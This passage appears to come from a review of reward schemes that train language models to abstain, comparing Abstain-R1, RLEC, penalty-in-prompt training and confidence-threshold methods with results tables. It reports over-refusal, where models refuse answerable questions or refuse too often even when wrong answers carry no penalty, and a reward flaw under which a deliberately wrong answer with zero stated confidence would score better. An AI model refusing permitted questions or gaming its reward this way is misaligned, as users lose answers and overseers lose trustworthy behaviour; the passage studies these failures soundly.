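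The final version did not clearly beat the fixed reward either. On AbstentionBench, a collection of question sets on which models should sometimes abstain, it had the higher F1 score on 17 of 31 sets and the higher accuracy on 11 of 24. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would win at least 17 of the 31 F1 comparisons by luck about 36% of the time. According to the abstract, it had the best F1 score in five of six categories, but the results section lists one category for Llama and two for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run. Adding 0.3 times the correction made performance collapse, but adding 0.5 or 1 times did not, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be large.

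*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adapts the abstention reward to search agents, models that look up information before answering. For each training question, it first measures how often a version of the model that never abstains answers correctly. It multiplies this success rate by a "courage" factor and subtracts the result from one to get the base reward for abstaining. Abstaining therefore earns close to 1 on a question that the earlier model always got wrong, and little on one it nearly always got right.

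A second term calculated over the whole batch lowers the reward for refusing, to counter collapse. A graded success rate is more informative than TruthRL's all-or-nothing label, but it was also measured before the abstention training. The batch penalty can correct the overall refusal rate without correcting an outdated estimate for a particular question.

### Questions that have no answer

*Abstain-R1* sets the reward by whether the question can be answered at all. Its unanswerable questions are clear in meaning but lack a necessary condition, rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

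| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct clarification | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | 0.3 |

A clarification explains what is missing, and a small language model checks it against a reference during training.

On answerable questions, this reverses the usual order, because abstaining earns less than a wrong answer. The reason is that the model can't see the label. Suppose it gives a question probability a of having no answer and, if there is one, has probability p of getting it right. Abstaining with a correct clarification then earns more than answering when

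a > (1 − a)(1 + p).

For p = 0.5, the model should abstain only if a is above 60%. Without the penalty for refusing answerable questions, the threshold would be 33%. The penalty therefore discourages the model from refusing questions just because they look slightly suspicious.

The reward teaches the model to recognise defective questions, but it also encourages guessing on any question that clearly has an answer, however little the model knows. For example, everyone has a birthday, so a wrong date would receive a higher reward than "I don't know".

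*Abstain-R1* trained Qwen2.5-3B, first on worked examples and then with GRPO on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows the results on its own test set. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other two outcomes.

| Version | Answerable: correct / wrong / refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: correct clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 / 32.4 / 18.8 | 9.4% | 0.6% |
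| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 / 32.0 / 0.5 | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Refusing an answerable question earns 0 | 46.1 / 17.7 / 36.2 | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Refusing an answerable question earns −0.5 | 57.1 / 20.1 / 22.8 | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Refusing an answerable question earns −1 | 57.2 / 22.4 / 20.4 | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut refusals of answerable questions from 36% to 20%, as intended, but the model also identified fewer unanswerable ones. With a penalty of 1, it still refused more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, which refused 58.4%. It also improved on two benchmarks not seen in training, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware.

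Training preserved performance on answerable questions relative to the original model, as the paper concludes, but accuracy was 10.3 points lower than in the version trained without unanswerable questions. The final model still refused one answerable question in five. None of the main comparisons uses a fixed ternary reward, so they don't show whether the reversed order does better.

The clarifications depended mainly on the supervised examples. Without training on them, the model refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave a correct clarification for only 8.5%. Removing just the clarification reward lowered correct clarifications from 55.1% to 50.2%.

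Extra rewards can also have unintended effects. One of the reasoning rewards Wei and colleagues tried multiplied the outcome reward by one plus a reasoning score, so wrong answers with better reasoning received larger penalties.

### One model that is told the penalty

The methods described so far don't let the user choose the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to allow this by training a single mathematics model with several penalties. For each training problem, they drew the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stated it in the prompt and applied it in the reward.

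The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the five models trained separately with those penalties. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one that was told the penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. If the model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward over training is

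share correct − E[λ] · share wrong,

where E[λ] is the average penalty. Ignoring the prompt therefore turns the task into ordinary training with λ = 3.6, which is easier to learn than a separate policy for each penalty. The model can earn more only if training also discovers how to use the number in the prompt.

A similar attempt failed more completely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1 for each problem, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics. The model's rates of refusal and wrong answers hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

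The averaging argument may help explain the excess refusals. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, and its average over all thresholds is infinite. A model that ignored the threshold would therefore maximise its average reward by refusing anything it might get wrong. GRPO's division would have reduced the effect of the largest penalties, however.

As described earlier, He and colleagues traced the failure to that division, which hides the size of the penalty in most groups. Their own method, RLEC, removes it and then has to keep the largest penalties from dominating the updates. For a required confidence of p, it multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, giving

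(1 − p)^b for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −p(1 − p)^(b−1) for a wrong answer.

The multiplication leaves the break-even confidence at p and changes only how much each question counts in training. At p = 0.9, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9 when b = 0. When b = 1, they score 0.1 and −0.9. He and colleagues raise b steadily from 0 to 1. The strong early penalties teach the model to distinguish the targets, and the weaker later ones keep training stable.

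The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for five passes over 30,000 mathematics and factual questions, with accuracy targets of up to 0.9. When they raised the target in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points below the highest target.

A TruthRL model's behavior barely changed with the stated target, as expected, since its penalty was fixed during training. That comparison measures how well a user can control the model. Comparing wrong answers at equal abstention rates would better test whether a flexible model is as reliable as one trained for a single penalty.

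The division can't explain the weak response Mohamadi and colleagues found, because they used Dr. GRPO, which omits it. But they left the penalties unscaled, so groups at λ = 10 may have dominated training. They also trained on far fewer problems, most of which the model could solve. Even their separate models rarely abstained at penalties from 1 to 5, so the single model had little to learn from most of the stated values. Running RLEC on the same problems would show how much the scaling matters.

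### Stated confidence with a threshold applied afterwards

Wu and colleagues got better results by having a program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. The model always answers and states a confidence p, and the program withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. Che and colleagues recommend the same arrangement to prevent blanket refusal.

The training reward comes from a ternary one. For a given threshold t, let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which puts the break-even confidence at t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

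reward = 2pv − p²,

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the model states p = q. A stated confidence of 0 always earns 0, as abstaining does under TruthRL's reward.

The same reward can be written as v − (p − v)², one point for being right minus a penalty for misplaced confidence. Che and colleagues argue that the first part must carry more weight than the second. If the penalty were doubled, a model with a 20% chance of being right would score −0.12 on average by stating 20% confidence. It would score 0, which is better, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

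On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the model trained this way got 75.5% right, compared with 70.5% for the same model trained with a binary reward. Its stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.03 compared with 0.22.

The paper, which also appeared at ICLR 2026, makes a stronger claim about BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. When allowed to withhold answers, its four-billion-parameter models improved their ratio of right to wrong answers by more than GPT-5 did. The headline score of 0.806 means that the small model's ratio, averaged over all thresholds, was about 2.2 times what it was without abstention, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-5. But without abstention, GPT-5 got 68% of the problems right and the small model 38.5%. By these figures, GPT-5 still gave about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one when it could abstain,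 and the small model 1.4.

The skill transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure knowledge, the model trained on mathematics answered 5.8% of questions correctly. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, a gap that is still too large for a user to trust a threshold.

Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with models trained at fixed penalties, but Mohamadi and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH. They trained one model with RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that also rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. For each penalty λ, they withheld the model's answers when its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ), then compared its average score with that of the model trained at that penalty. The last column gives the difference in points per 100 problems.

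| λ | Threshold | Correct: RLCR / fixed penalty | Wrong: RLCR / fixed penalty | Abstained: RLCR / fixed penalty | Lead of fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 / 88.5 | 11.3 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 87.6 | 7.4 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 85.8 | 5.8 / 6.1 | 13.2 / 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 81.8 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 13.3 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 62.9 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 54.7 / 34.4 | 18.6 |

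If confidence were perfectly accurate and the answers were the same, the two approaches would make identical decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the fixed-penalty models did better because they had to learn only one decision, while RLCR had to estimate confidence accurately everywhere.

Part of the fixed-penalty model's lead comes from the choice of thresholds, though. RLCR's results at 67% and 83% are almost identical, so the model rarely stated a confidence between those values. At λ = 10, using the 83% threshold instead of the prescribed 91% would have raised RLCR's score from about 17 to 23 and cut the lead to about 12 points. At λ = 2, the 50% threshold would have cut the lead from 4.4 points to about 1.2. A developer could find better thresholds on a separate set of questions without retraining the model.

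The fixed-penalty models had another advantage, because Mohamadi and colleagues chose a checkpoint for each penalty but used a single RLCR checkpoint for all five. Even so, a lead of 12 points at λ = 10 is large. On this benchmark, training for a specific penalty worked better when that penalty was very high and known in advance. At penalties of 2 or less, the RLCR model with well-chosen thresholds came within about 1.5 points of the separately trained models.
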